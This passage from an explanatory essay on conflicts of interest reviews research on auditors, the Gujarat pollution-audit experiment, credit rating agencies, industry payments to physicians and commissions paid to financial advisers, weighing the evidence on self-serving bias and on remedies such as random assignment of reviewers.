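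In 2020, the original researchers and two colleagues published six further studies, including a close repeat of one of the laboratory experiments with more than a thousand participants, and found no benefit from signing first. They also noticed that the two groups of drivers had very different mileages before the study began, which should not happen if the forms had been assigned at random. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper that September. In 2023, the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments too.

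The experiments in which people learn their stake late do not depend on this result. A pledge reminds people to be honest when they already know what they stand to gain, whereas in these experiments the order is changed so that they don't know it while they read.

### Judging before the stake is known

Experts could assess the evidence before they learn which answer pays. A forensic psychologist, for example, could score a file before hearing whether the prosecution or the defence had sent it. She should probably also write the score down, because she would then at least have to explain any later change. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's experiments did not test written judgments, since their advisers assessed the ball only in their heads.

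Hiding the stake until the expert has made her final judgment gives stronger protection, because she can't favour an answer if she doesn't know which one benefits her. But if experts can choose whether to have it hidden, those who most need this protection will tend to decline it. Advisers who had asked to see their commission first were more likely to decline. Studies that Saccardo and Serra-Garcia cite show a similar reluctance in working life. Scientific reviewers largely support a system that hides authors' names from them, yet few authors ask for it, especially at prestigious institutions. In a mock hiring exercise, 91 percent of people chose to hide potentially biasing information about candidates, but few employers hide it. A compulsory rule looks more promising, since advisers who had wanted to see the commission first gave less self-serving advice when the researchers made them look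 at the ball first.

Many experts know their stake before they read any evidence. An auditor knows which company is paying her when she opens its books, and an employee who tests her company's product knows who employs her. An organisation may be able to remove names from a file or pass a close question to someone outside the engagement, but it can't make the auditor unaware of her stake, like a study participant who hasn't yet learned her side.

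Arguing against themselves may help people in that position. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) used the motorcycle case again, this time telling all participants their roles before they read it, and asked some to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. The gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the proportion of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. The study had only about fifty pairs, so the true effect may well be smaller, as it turned out to be for the timing of roles. Otzipka and Volbert's disappointing result with a table of competing explanations is another reason for caution.

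An organisation can also fix its criteria before the results arrive, when nobody knows which answer each criterion will favour. This removes one opportunity for bias, since it is harder to reject a test after endorsing it in writing. It works less well if the people setting the criteria can already guess the results, because they can choose a lenient standard from the start.

Criteria also need interpreting. Babcock and Loewenstein review a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Both sides accepted pay in comparable districts as a sensible guide to fair pay, but they disagreed about which districts were comparable. The districts that union leaders listed paid teachers about $700 a year more on average than those that school board leaders listed, and strikes were more likely where the two lists were further apart. The capability thresholds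 that AI developers set in advance leave similar room for interpretation, and the developers can also revise them later.

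## Being paid by the party under review: auditors and rating agencies

US law requires every publicly traded company to pay for its own outside audit, so an auditor knows her financial stake from the start. The company's managers prepare the accounts, and they often earn more when the results look good. Traditionally, they also chose the auditor, negotiated the fee and decided whether to keep the auditor for another year. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which shifted some of that power to independent directors, but the company still hires and pays its auditor.

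Managers propose a figure or an accounting method, and the auditor decides whether it complies with the rules. She rarely produces her own valuation. If she is satisfied, she signs a "clean" opinion, as auditors do in the vast majority of cases. If she objects, the managers can give way, argue with her or look for a more agreeable audit firm.

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, review evidence that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, which gives an auditor a reason to avoid writing one. They also review evidence that people are more willing to approve a self-serving proposal from someone else than to make the same proposal themselves. Asking an auditor only to accept or reject a client's figure may therefore make her more lenient than asking her to produce her own.

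Competition made losing a client more expensive for accounting firms. Firms once billed junior auditors at about four times what they cost to employ, but by the 1990s the ratio was often below two, according to the 1997 article in MIT Sloan Management Review that called auditor independence impossible. It could fall below one when a firm was trying to win a rival's client. A firm that audits at a loss in the first year has to keep the client or sell it more profitable services to recover the money. By 1999, work other than auditing brought in 66 percent of the major firms' revenue and 70 percent of their profits. A large firm can survive losing almost any single client, but the loss may harm the career of the partner who manages the account.

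### Moral seduction

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that pressure of this kind builds slowly, and that most professionals don't notice how far it has moved their conclusions. They call this moral seduction and illustrate it with an imaginary auditor. In the first year, she lets a client keep an accounting practice that is barely permissible. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and she overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third, she approves accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are hiding what they have done together.

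Each time an auditor approves a client's treatment of an item, it becomes harder for her to object the next year. In the first year she would only have had to disagree with the client, but by the third she would also have to admit that she was wrong twice. Speaking up would immediately lose her income and standing, while staying quiet risks a larger penalty that may never come. People who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a bigger one tend to gamble.

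A client could also gradually get a large overstatement past an auditor who had nothing to hide, if she judged each year's accounts against the previous year's. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she would reject a 10 percent overstatement of profit but wouldn't notice a change of less than 3 percentage points from what she last accepted. A client that added 2.5 points a year would reach 10 percent in the fourth year without her noticing.

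The imaginary auditor begins with a doubtful but possibly sincere judgment and ends in corruption. A threat of punishment may do little in the first year, when she thinks she is being reasonable, and by the fourth it may give her another reason to keep quiet. This suggests the best time to intervene is before she has past decisions to defend. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues therefore want companies to change audit firms at fixed intervals, since a new firm has no reason to protect the old one's decisions.

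The theory of moral seduction centrally predicts that sudden ethical lapses will be rarer than gradual ones, but its authors list this prediction as a subject for future research. They cite several studies in which audit quality declined the longer the auditor had worked for the client. This fits the theory, but familiarity or hopes of a job with the client could produce the same decline. They also acknowledge mixed results from research on compulsory changes of audit firm, which bring in an auditor who owes less to the client's managers but also knows less about the client's business.

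### The same accounts, for two kinds of client

An auditor may lean towards a client as soon as it hires her, although the theory concerns relationships that develop over years. Moore and colleagues tested this in the first experiment of their 2010 paper, before the two that used the invented E-Settle deal. They gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms. The auditors had worked in the profession for five years on average, and nine later asked the researchers to leave out their answers. The researchers chose problems to which the rules gave no clear answer, such as when a company may count revenue and whether it may treat certain spending as an asset instead of an immediate cost.

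Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering an investment in the company. Those working for the company approved its accounting in 29 percent of cases on average, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor. The difference is statistically significant, with an effect size of about 0.37.

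The auditors also said what they thought the correct accounting would be. Those working for the company gave answers more favourable to it, but this difference was smaller and not statistically significant. (The paper prints two statistics for this result that can't both be right, and its averages fit the non-significant one better.) So the experiment gives clearer evidence that a client affects what auditors will accept than that it affects what they think is correct.

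Having auditors work out the correct accounting before they saw the company's version, rather than after, did not significantly reduce their approvals. This is weak evidence against one of the remedies in the 2006 article, which would have auditors make independent assessments instead of ratifying the client's. It is weak because the experiment was small and every auditor had to give her own view at some point.

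The cases were hypothetical, so no real client or fee depended on the answers. The auditors were also unusually wary. The consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice over Enron. In practice, auditors approve almost everything, but this group rejected nearly three-quarters of the proposed accounting, though the researchers had chosen aggressive proposals. Moore and colleagues find it striking that such a weak reminder of who was paying affected people who were so wary.

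In their comparison with the investor's auditors, Moore and colleagues assume that an investor wants the truth, but an investor about to risk money may prefer an auditor who errs on the side of caution. The eight-point gap could therefore come from both leniency in one group of auditors and strictness in the other, as with the plaintiffs and defendants in the motorcycle case.

### The dispute over auditor independence

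Politicians argued about whether to change this system before researchers had much evidence. In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed to stop auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. Kenneth Lay, the chairman of Enron, sent the SEC a letter saying that Andersen's double role as Enron's auditor and consultant was valuable to investors. According to Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, Andersen's David Duncan actually wrote the letter. Forty-six members of Congress, who had received millions of dollars from the big accounting firms, called or wrote to the SEC's chairman to question the plan. The SEC's final rules identified certain services that would impair an auditor's independence, but mostly let auditors keep consulting as long as companies disclosed it.

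The Sarbanes-Oxley Act went further two years later, but Moore, Tetlock and colleagues think it mostly improved appearances. It requires the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years, but the company can keep the same firm. It restricts consulting but not tax services, and lets the regulator grant exemptions. Moore and colleagues would prefer that auditors sell only audits and that each company appoint a firm for a fixed period, perhaps five years, during which it could not dismiss that firm. They also discuss having companies buy insurance against false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, and would lose money if the auditor was too lenient.

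Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, replied that the work he was answering had paid too little attention to how the reforms changed the incentives of clients as well as auditors. The objection is reasonable, because a chief executive who is personally liable for false accounts may propose fewer of them, and a biased auditor would then do less harm. Nelson wanted more research into the effects of the existing reforms. His earlier survey, *A Review of Experimental and Archival Conflicts-of-Interest Research in Auditing* (2005), described auditors as weighing reasons to give in to a client against reasons to resist. He also complained there that many of the new rules had been introduced with little regard for the evidence.

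In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that waiting was riskier than reform, and that the industry had used arguments like Nelson's to protect a system that paid it well. The industry may have done so, but that has no bearing on whether Nelson was right. The two sides disagreed mainly about who had to prove their case. Nelson thought reformers should first find out what the new rules had done, while Bazerman and colleagues thought the existing system was already bad enough to justify changing it.

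### Do higher fees make auditors more lenient?

Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from company records. Researchers often look at going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive the coming year. Managers dislike these warnings, so an auditor who wants to keep a valuable consulting contract might be reluctant to issue one.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant link between an auditor's readiness to issue a going-concern warning and its consulting fees, audit fees or total fees. The results held up under several methods of analysis. One explanation is that auditors fear lawsuits and a damaged reputation more than they value the fees. A later study, *Auditor Fees and Going-Concern Reporting Decisions on Bankrupt Companies*, looked at 203 American companies that went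 bankrupt between 2002 and 2013, for which a warning would have been correct. Again, auditors with higher consulting fees were not significantly less likely to have given one.

Other studies have had different results. *The effect of non-audit fees and industry specialization* (Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange, 2022) found that auditors in Australia with higher consulting fees issued fewer going-concern opinions to companies in distress. These auditors may have been lenient, or they may have known their clients better and so given fewer false alarms. The profession has long argued that consulting teaches an auditor about a client. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues list three studies suggesting that high consulting fees biased auditors and six that challenge that conclusion.

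The absence of a link could also reflect a poor measure. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that going-concern opinions may not be sensitive enough to detect a loss of independence. Bias is probably also weakest in these opinions, because when a company is close to collapse the facts are fairly plain and an auditor who stays silent can expect a lawsuit. A dispute over whether an error is material, like Duncan's at Enron, leaves more to judgment and is much less likely to become public.

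Even with a perfect measure, these studies would miss any bias that all auditors share from being hired by their clients, because they only compare auditors who earn more from a client with auditors who earn less. The fee studies are good evidence against the claim that more consulting money reliably buys a more lenient opinion, but they provide little evidence about what would happen if clients stopped hiring their own auditors.

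### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Researchers created the missing comparison group in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires a certified firm, which is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and water, and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and an audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row.

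The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out, but factories reported paying about 24,000 on average, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

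The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to go on as before. For the rest, they changed the arrangement in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and it had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
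- Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked a sample of the factories that still hired their own auditors. Those factories' auditors did not know that this might happen, and their pay did not depend on it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the independent engineers' findings under both arrangements.

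| | Factories that hired their own auditor | Factories with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to the engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to the auditors | 73% | 39% |

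Under the old arrangement, auditors wrongly reported 29 percent of readings as legal, roughly two-thirds of all the violations the engineers found. Under the new arrangement the figure fell to about 5 percent, or one violation in seven. For airborne particles, auditors whom the factories had chosen put nearly three-quarters of their readings just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it. The engineers' readings did not cluster there, as they would have if the factories had really been aiming for the limit. The new arrangement did not end the practice, since assigned auditors still reported far more readings in that band than the engineers found.

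In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when the researchers had assigned it to the factory, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the engineers' reading from the auditor's, found a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

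Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, pollution readings at factories with assigned auditors averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts. Those factories risked the most from honest reports, since the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its power less than 10 percent of the time when a reading was under one and a half times the limit, but more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence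 of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment can't show how much random assignment, central payment, re-checking and the bonus each contributed, because every factory in the new scheme got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. With checks alone, a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business from factories. If the researchers had assigned auditors but let factories set the fee, the fee might not have covered the cost of measuring anything.

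The bonus was the only part of the new scheme to start separately, at the beginning of the second year. Auditors' readings from factories in the scheme then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, while readings elsewhere stayed flat. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, though the researchers had not randomised the timing and something else may have changed that year. Assigned auditors already reported higher pollution in the first year, so the bonus can't explain the whole improvement. There is also tentative evidence that the checks helped. Auditors working for factories outside the scheme became more accurate after the engineers had re-checked one of their clients.

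The Gujarat experiment does not prove that central payment alone would make auditors honest. Nor is it good evidence about self-serving bias, since Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were fabricating data. Re-checks and bonuses suit that problem well because they make deliberate lying riskier and less rewarding. But they require something to check against, such as a second measurement of the same chimney ten days later, and a judgment about whether an error is material can't be checked that way. Random assignment may transfer better to professions that rely on judgment, because it removes the auditor's reason to please a client, whether or not the auditor is aware of it. The Gujarat results are consistent with this but don't test it.

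The reform seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues' rough estimate is a cost of $1,300 per factory and a benefit of $7,300 from cleaner air and water. They warn that the effect could fade if auditors and engineers began to collude. Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study. The new guidelines require random assignment and re-checking, according to the research network J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

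### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings depend more on judgment than pollution readings do. A rating agency grades a bond by how likely the borrower is to repay it, and a higher grade lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors once paid for ratings through subscriptions. Around 1970 the agencies began charging borrowers instead, which gave the agencies the same conflict of interest that auditors have.

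Of the two largest American rating agencies, Moody's was already charging borrowers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's switched. While investors paid Standard & Poor's, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it began charging borrowers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds where the agency could expect larger fees or where the borrower's credit was weaker.

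Using Moody's as a benchmark addresses the most obvious objection, that bonds in general became safer or riskier after 1974, because such a change should have affected both agencies' ratings. It is also hard to explain otherwise why the increase was limited to bonds with more money at stake or weaker borrowers. But the timing of the switch was not random, and Standard & Poor's may have changed its methods at the same time. Higher ratings are not necessarily worse, either, since investors who pay for ratings may prefer an agency that is too cautious. The ratings also don't show whether the analysts believed them.

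Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of more recent ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies from one agency that charged borrowers and another that charged investors, and found a wider gap where the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of loans or other debts. The team that monitored the securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The difference between the two teams' judgments also predicted later downgrades, which suggests the agency had the information to give better ratings than it did.

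Regulators have mostly restricted how clients pay their reviewers but left clients free to choose them. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement requiring rating agencies to collect payment up front. American auditors may not accept commissions or contingent fees from the companies they audit, according to the Journal of Accountancy. These rules prevent a client from paying more for a favourable answer, but the client can still switch reviewers after an unfavourable one.

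## Gifts and fees: physicians

Unlike an auditor, who may lose a client by upsetting it, a physician who accepts lunch from a drug company has no contract to lose and can prescribe whatever she likes afterwards. If the lunch affects her prescribing, it does so through goodwill or through what the sales representative told her. Fees are a more direct incentive, because under many payment systems a physician earns money each time she treats someone, and more for some treatments than for others.

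Most gifts are small. Carey, Lieber and Miller (2020), in *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D*, counted nearly four million payments between 2013 and 2015, totaling almost $1 billion. They studied drugs covered by the prescription plan of Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. More than 95 percent of the payments were food, and the average meal was worth $16.

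In a laboratory experiment, Chao (2015) found that people return a favour simply because someone meant to do them one, even if it was of little use to them and the giver had an ulterior motive. This could explain why a $16 lunch can influence a physician, even though any physician can afford one, but the experiment did not involve prescribing.

### Meals and prescribing

DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for Medicare beneficiaries*, compared physicians' company-sponsored meals with their prescriptions for four brand-name drugs. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors who accept industry lunches prescribe more promoted drugs* gives the results for physicians who received a single meal promoting one of the drugs. Their odds of prescribing that drug instead of a similar one were 1.18 times those of other physicians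 for the cholesterol drug rosuvastatin, 1.52 and 1.70 times for two blood pressure drugs, and 2.18 times for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Physicians who had more meals, or meals costing over $20, prescribed the drugs even more.

An odds ratio of 2.18 can correspond to a small absolute increase. If other physicians chose desvenlafaxine for 1 percent of comparable patients (an invented figure), those who had received the meal would choose it for about 2.2 percent. England and Daud (2016) call the absolute increase relatively small in *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications*.

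Mitchell and colleagues (2021), in *Are Financial Payments From the Pharmaceutical Industry Associated With Physician Prescribing?*, reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. Thirty of the studies found a positive association between payments and prescribing in every analysis, and the other six had mixed results, according to Physician's Weekly (2020). The reviewers thought that payments probably caused the extra prescribing, because it followed the payments and rose with their size, according to I.M. Matters' *Pharma payments associated with increased prescribing, systematic review finds* (2020).

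This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies monitor prescribing and direct their meals to physicians who already prescribe a lot. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that physicians who would later receive a payment for a drug were already prescribing 9 percent more of it, by cost, than those who never would. If companies spend most on the heaviest prescribers, larger payments will accompany more prescribing even if the payments have no effect. *Nothing for Something* (Carey, Daly and Li, 2024) reports that more than half of the 36 studies did not account for this targeting, so those studies could all overstate the payments' effect.

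*Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* compares physicians who received payments in 2016 with similar physicians who did not. In 2017, the paid physicians had about 58 more insulin claims each. Their claims had risen by only 2.4 more than the other group's since 2016, so nearly all of the gap already existed that year. Some of it may have come from meals that companies had bought them earlier, and some from companies choosing to pay physicians who were already keen to prescribe insulin.

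### The same physicians before and after payment

Carey, Lieber and Miller dealt with targeting by following the same physicians month by month. In simplified form, they assumed that

spending on a drug = this physician's usual spending on it + that month's trend for the drug + effect of payment + chance

The first term removes lasting differences between keen and reluctant prescribers. The second removes anything that affects all physicians, such as television advertising. The researchers estimated the third term separately for each month before and after a physician's first payment. They found no sign of a rise in prescribing before the payment, as there would have been if companies had been choosing physicians whose prescribing was already rising.

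Prescribing began to increase in the month of the first payment. Over the following year, a physician had 1.8 percent more patients on the drug, and spending on it was 7.6 percent higher. The increase had faded by about the end of the year. It was only slightly smaller for payments of $20 or less, which suggests that a rule against expensive gifts would miss most of the problem.

These percentages don't measure the effect of one lunch, because physicians who received a first payment averaged 2.8 payments over twelve months, and most meals came with a sales visit. The study therefore can't show how much of the increase came from goodwill and how much from the sales pitch. It also can't rule out that some physicians agreed to a visit because they had just become interested in the drug.

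The visits appear to be a good investment for the companies. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimate, in a calculation they call speculative, that a company spends about $600 on a physician over the year and receives about $3,000 in extra sales. They cite studies of single drug types that found larger effects on prescribing, including a 73 percent increase for cholesterol drugs, so the effect may vary widely between drugs.

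### Does contact with companies help patients?

Defenders of these visits say that company representatives tell busy physicians about new evidence. Mitchell disagrees, and told Healio in *Pharmaceutical payments, increased prescribing go hand in hand* (2020) that accepting gifts "makes us worse doctors". More prescribing could be better or worse for patients, and studies that measured quality directly have had mixed results.

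Carey, Lieber and Miller looked for two kinds of harm. They first examined whether physicians who had taken payments from a drug's original maker kept patients on the expensive version after the patent expired and other companies could sell cheaper generic copies. For five major drugs, these physicians switched patients to the generic at least as quickly as physicians who had not taken payments. State laws that allow or require pharmacists to substitute the generic may have helped patients switch.

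The researchers then scored every drug in three classes by how well it worked in clinical trials, using measures such as cholesterol reduction. The average effectiveness of the drugs physicians prescribed hardly changed after a payment, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than 0.007 standard deviations. But each drug had a single score for all patients, so the test would not detect a physician giving a good drug to the wrong patient, and it did not count side effects.

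Carey, Daly and Li used a harder test, survival among Medicare patients with cancer. Spending on a cancer drug rose by 4 percent in the year after a physician received a payment. If physicians had learned something that prolonged lives, fewer of their patients should have died. The researchers found no improvement and could rule out a fall in one-year mortality of more than about 0.74 percentage points. Physicians had also begun treating patients who were less likely to die, which should have lowered the death rate even if the drugs did nothing. The researchers measured deaths over only one and two years, so they could have missed a later benefit to those patients.

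Other studies that Carey, Daly and Li cite found signs of harm. In one, cancer treatment followed medical guidelines less closely after marketing. In another, marketing led physicians to prescribe blood thinners to more patients who had a medical reason not to take them.

The best evidence for the defenders is *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2025), a study of heart drugs. Some teaching hospitals restrict contact with drug companies, which also affects how much the companies pay physicians elsewhere. The researchers used those differences to estimate how payments affect prescribing. In their economic model, high drug prices lead physicians to prescribe too little, and payments push prescribing back towards the best level, though at great financial cost. Whether patients gain depends on how much physicians would otherwise under-prescribe, for example out of habit. The researchers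 estimated this from clinical data and concluded that patients benefited in this case.

The conclusion depends on the model and concerns one class of drugs, but the reasoning is sound. If physicians prescribe too little of a useful drug, a bias in its favour can bring them closer to the right amount. But the bias isn't a reliable way to improve care, because companies have the same reason to promote drugs that physicians already overprescribe. There is good evidence that marketing visits with small gifts increase prescribing and cost money, but it doesn't establish that they harm patients' health on average.

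### How physicians justify gifts

Many physicians know that critics consider gifts improper, and accept them anyway. In *Because I'm Worth It*, Sah and Loewenstein (2010) tested whether one reason is that physicians feel they have earned a reward. They surveyed 301 residents, qualified doctors still training in a specialty, and told them the survey was about quality of life and values. In ten of the questions, the residents judged how acceptable various benefits from industry were, from company-sponsored classes to gifts for personal use.

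The researchers randomly assigned residents to three groups. The first group began with the questions about gifts. The second first answered questions about their working hours, sleep, pay and debt. The third answered those same questions, then said whether they agreed with a statement that some physicians think stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average acceptability of gifts was 2.86 in the first group, 3.13 in the second and 3.44 in the third.

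Most residents rejected the justification, and only 37.5 percent agreed with it or were neutral. Sah and Loewenstein report that the reminders and the statement had the most effect on those who rejected it, which suggests that a justification can influence people who disagree with it. This finding is less certain than the main result because residents were more likely to agree when the statement came straight after the questions about hardship than when it came at the end, so those who rejected it may have differed across the three groups.

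Even residents' sense of hardship shifted with the answer options they were given. Residents earned about $42,000 a year on average. Some saw salary options that began at $0 to $100,000 and ended above $350,000, which put all of them near the bottom, and their options for hours of sleep had a similar effect. Half of these residents described their working conditions as no better than "okay", compared with 37 percent of those whose options made them look better off.

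The experiment measured opinions about gifts but did not offer any. Among the 90 paediatrics residents, the reminders alone had an effect too small to distinguish from chance, but adding the statement still had a clear effect. In the studies covered by *Medical Students' Exposure to and Attitudes about the Pharmaceutical Industry*, 48 to 80 percent of students gave the same excuse, citing financial hardship to justify gifts.

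Physicians also tend to think that gifts influence other physicians more than themselves. In a survey of internal medicine residents by Steinman and colleagues, 61 percent said gifts did not influence their own behaviour, but only 16 percent thought the same of their fellow residents, according to *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it*. Some may have been right about themselves, but the bias blind spot would produce this kind of difference.

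Physicians can deny that a gift influenced them even when their behaviour changes greatly. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, describes physicians who attended a drug company's all-expenses-paid symposium. They then prescribed two of the company's drugs about three times as often, but insisted that the trip had made no difference.

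*Attitudes and Relationship between Physicians and the Pharmaceutical Industry* reports that at a hospital in Lima, 70 percent of doctors who had little contact with sales representatives said that free samples affect prescribing, compared with 29 percent of those who had more. The doctors with more contact may have talked themselves into thinking the samples were harmless, or doctors who already thought so may have agreed to more visits.

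In their paper, Sah and Loewenstein suggest teaching medical students to recognise such excuses. In Medical Xpress (2010), however, Sah doubted that educating physicians about conflicts would make much difference, and Loewenstein said that gifts "should simply be prohibited". Their experiment tested neither remedy. A ban has the practical advantage of not requiring physicians to notice their own bias.

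### Fees for treatment

A ban on gifts would not remove the financial incentive in physicians' fees. Carey, Daly and Li studied cancer drugs that physicians gave to Medicare patients. Medicare paid the physicians 4.3 percent more than each drug's average sales price, so an expensive drug could earn them more than a cheap one.

The effect of fees is hard to measure by comparing physicians who charge different amounts, because their patients may differ too. Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, studied a change in fees that had little to do with patients. In 1997, Medicare merged many of the regions it uses to adjust payments, which raised fees in some areas and lowered them in others.

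On average, a 2 percent increase in fees led to 3 percent more care. Higher fees increased elective procedures such as cataract surgery much more than treatments that leave the physician less choice, as expected if incentives influence close decisions most. Non-radiologists also provided more MRI scans. The effects on patients' health appeared small, but Clemens and Gottlieb could not estimate them precisely.

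Higher fees may persuade a physician to work longer hours or buy a scanner, and her extra patients may need the care, so more treatment does not prove that her judgment is biased. Her choice between treatments for the same illness is better evidence of bias. In *Physicians' financial incentives and treatment choices in heart attack management*, Coey (2015) found that when insurers paid physicians more for invasive treatments, a larger share of heart attack patients received them. The pattern remained after he allowed for differences in diagnosis and in who provided the care.

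In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) examined whether patients' medical knowledge affects their treatment. Obstetricians usually earn more from a caesarean than from a vaginal birth, and most mothers can't easily judge whether they need one. Mothers who were physicians were about 10 percent less likely to have a caesarean than comparable non-physicians. Differences in which hospitals and obstetricians they used explained only a quarter of the gap.

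Physicians may have fewer caesareans simply because they are more reluctant to have surgery. To test this, Johnson and Rehavi compared hospitals in California owned by health maintenance organisations, insurers that also provide care, with other hospitals, where obstetricians have different financial incentives. If reluctance were the whole explanation, the incentives should affect caesarean rates equally among physicians and other mothers. But the 2013 version of their paper reports a large effect among other mothers and little effect among physicians. Physicians also had better health outcomes, which Johnson and Rehavi take as a sign that unnecessary caesareans harm patients, though physicians may also have been healthier in ways that the records did not show.

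An obstetrician with a sincere bias might recommend fewer caesareans to mothers who are physicians because they ask for reasons and are harder to convince, which would fit Kunda's account. But an obstetrician who knowingly recommended unnecessary surgery would also avoid suggesting it to someone likely to notice. Birth records can't show which explanation is right, though under either one the fee most influences the care of mothers who know least about medicine.

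## Commissions and sincere bad advice: financial advisers

Sincerity in bad advice is easier to test with financial advisers than with obstetricians, because advisers have savings of their own to invest. If an adviser recommends expensive funds only for the commission she earns by selling them, we would expect her to keep her own money somewhere cheaper, but if she thinks the funds are good, we would expect her to own them herself.

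Whether advisers believe their own bad advice affects the choice of remedy, because a rule requiring them to put clients first may have little effect on an adviser who thinks she already does.

### Testers with prepared portfolios

Clients often can't tell good advice from bad, so asking them about it reveals little. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, trained testers to pose as clients and sent them to advisers with different portfolios. Some testers appeared to chase returns, buying whatever had recently risen, a habit that can earn an adviser money. Others held portfolios that an adviser would gain by changing, such as one containing their employer's shares or one of index funds, which copy a whole market and charge very low fees.

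The advisers encouraged testers to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds, in which a manager picks the investments and charges higher fees. They did this even when the tester already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio. In those cases they were recommending changes to a portfolio that had little to correct, which goes further than leaving a client's mistake uncorrected out of ignorance or politeness. The advice fits their financial interests, but it would also fit a sincere belief that a good manager can beat the market.

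Such studies need a defensible standard for judging advice as bad. In a much larger study for the European Commission, raters judged almost 60 percent of the advice from 1,200 test visits in 27 countries unsuitable. But Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, object that the raters treated any recommendation to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, although under standard economic theory a diversified portfolio should include shares. They studied life insurance in India, where it is easier to tell which product is worse.

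### Life insurance agents in India

Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Whole life and endowment policies also include savings, so the customer pays much more each year and gets a sum back at the end.

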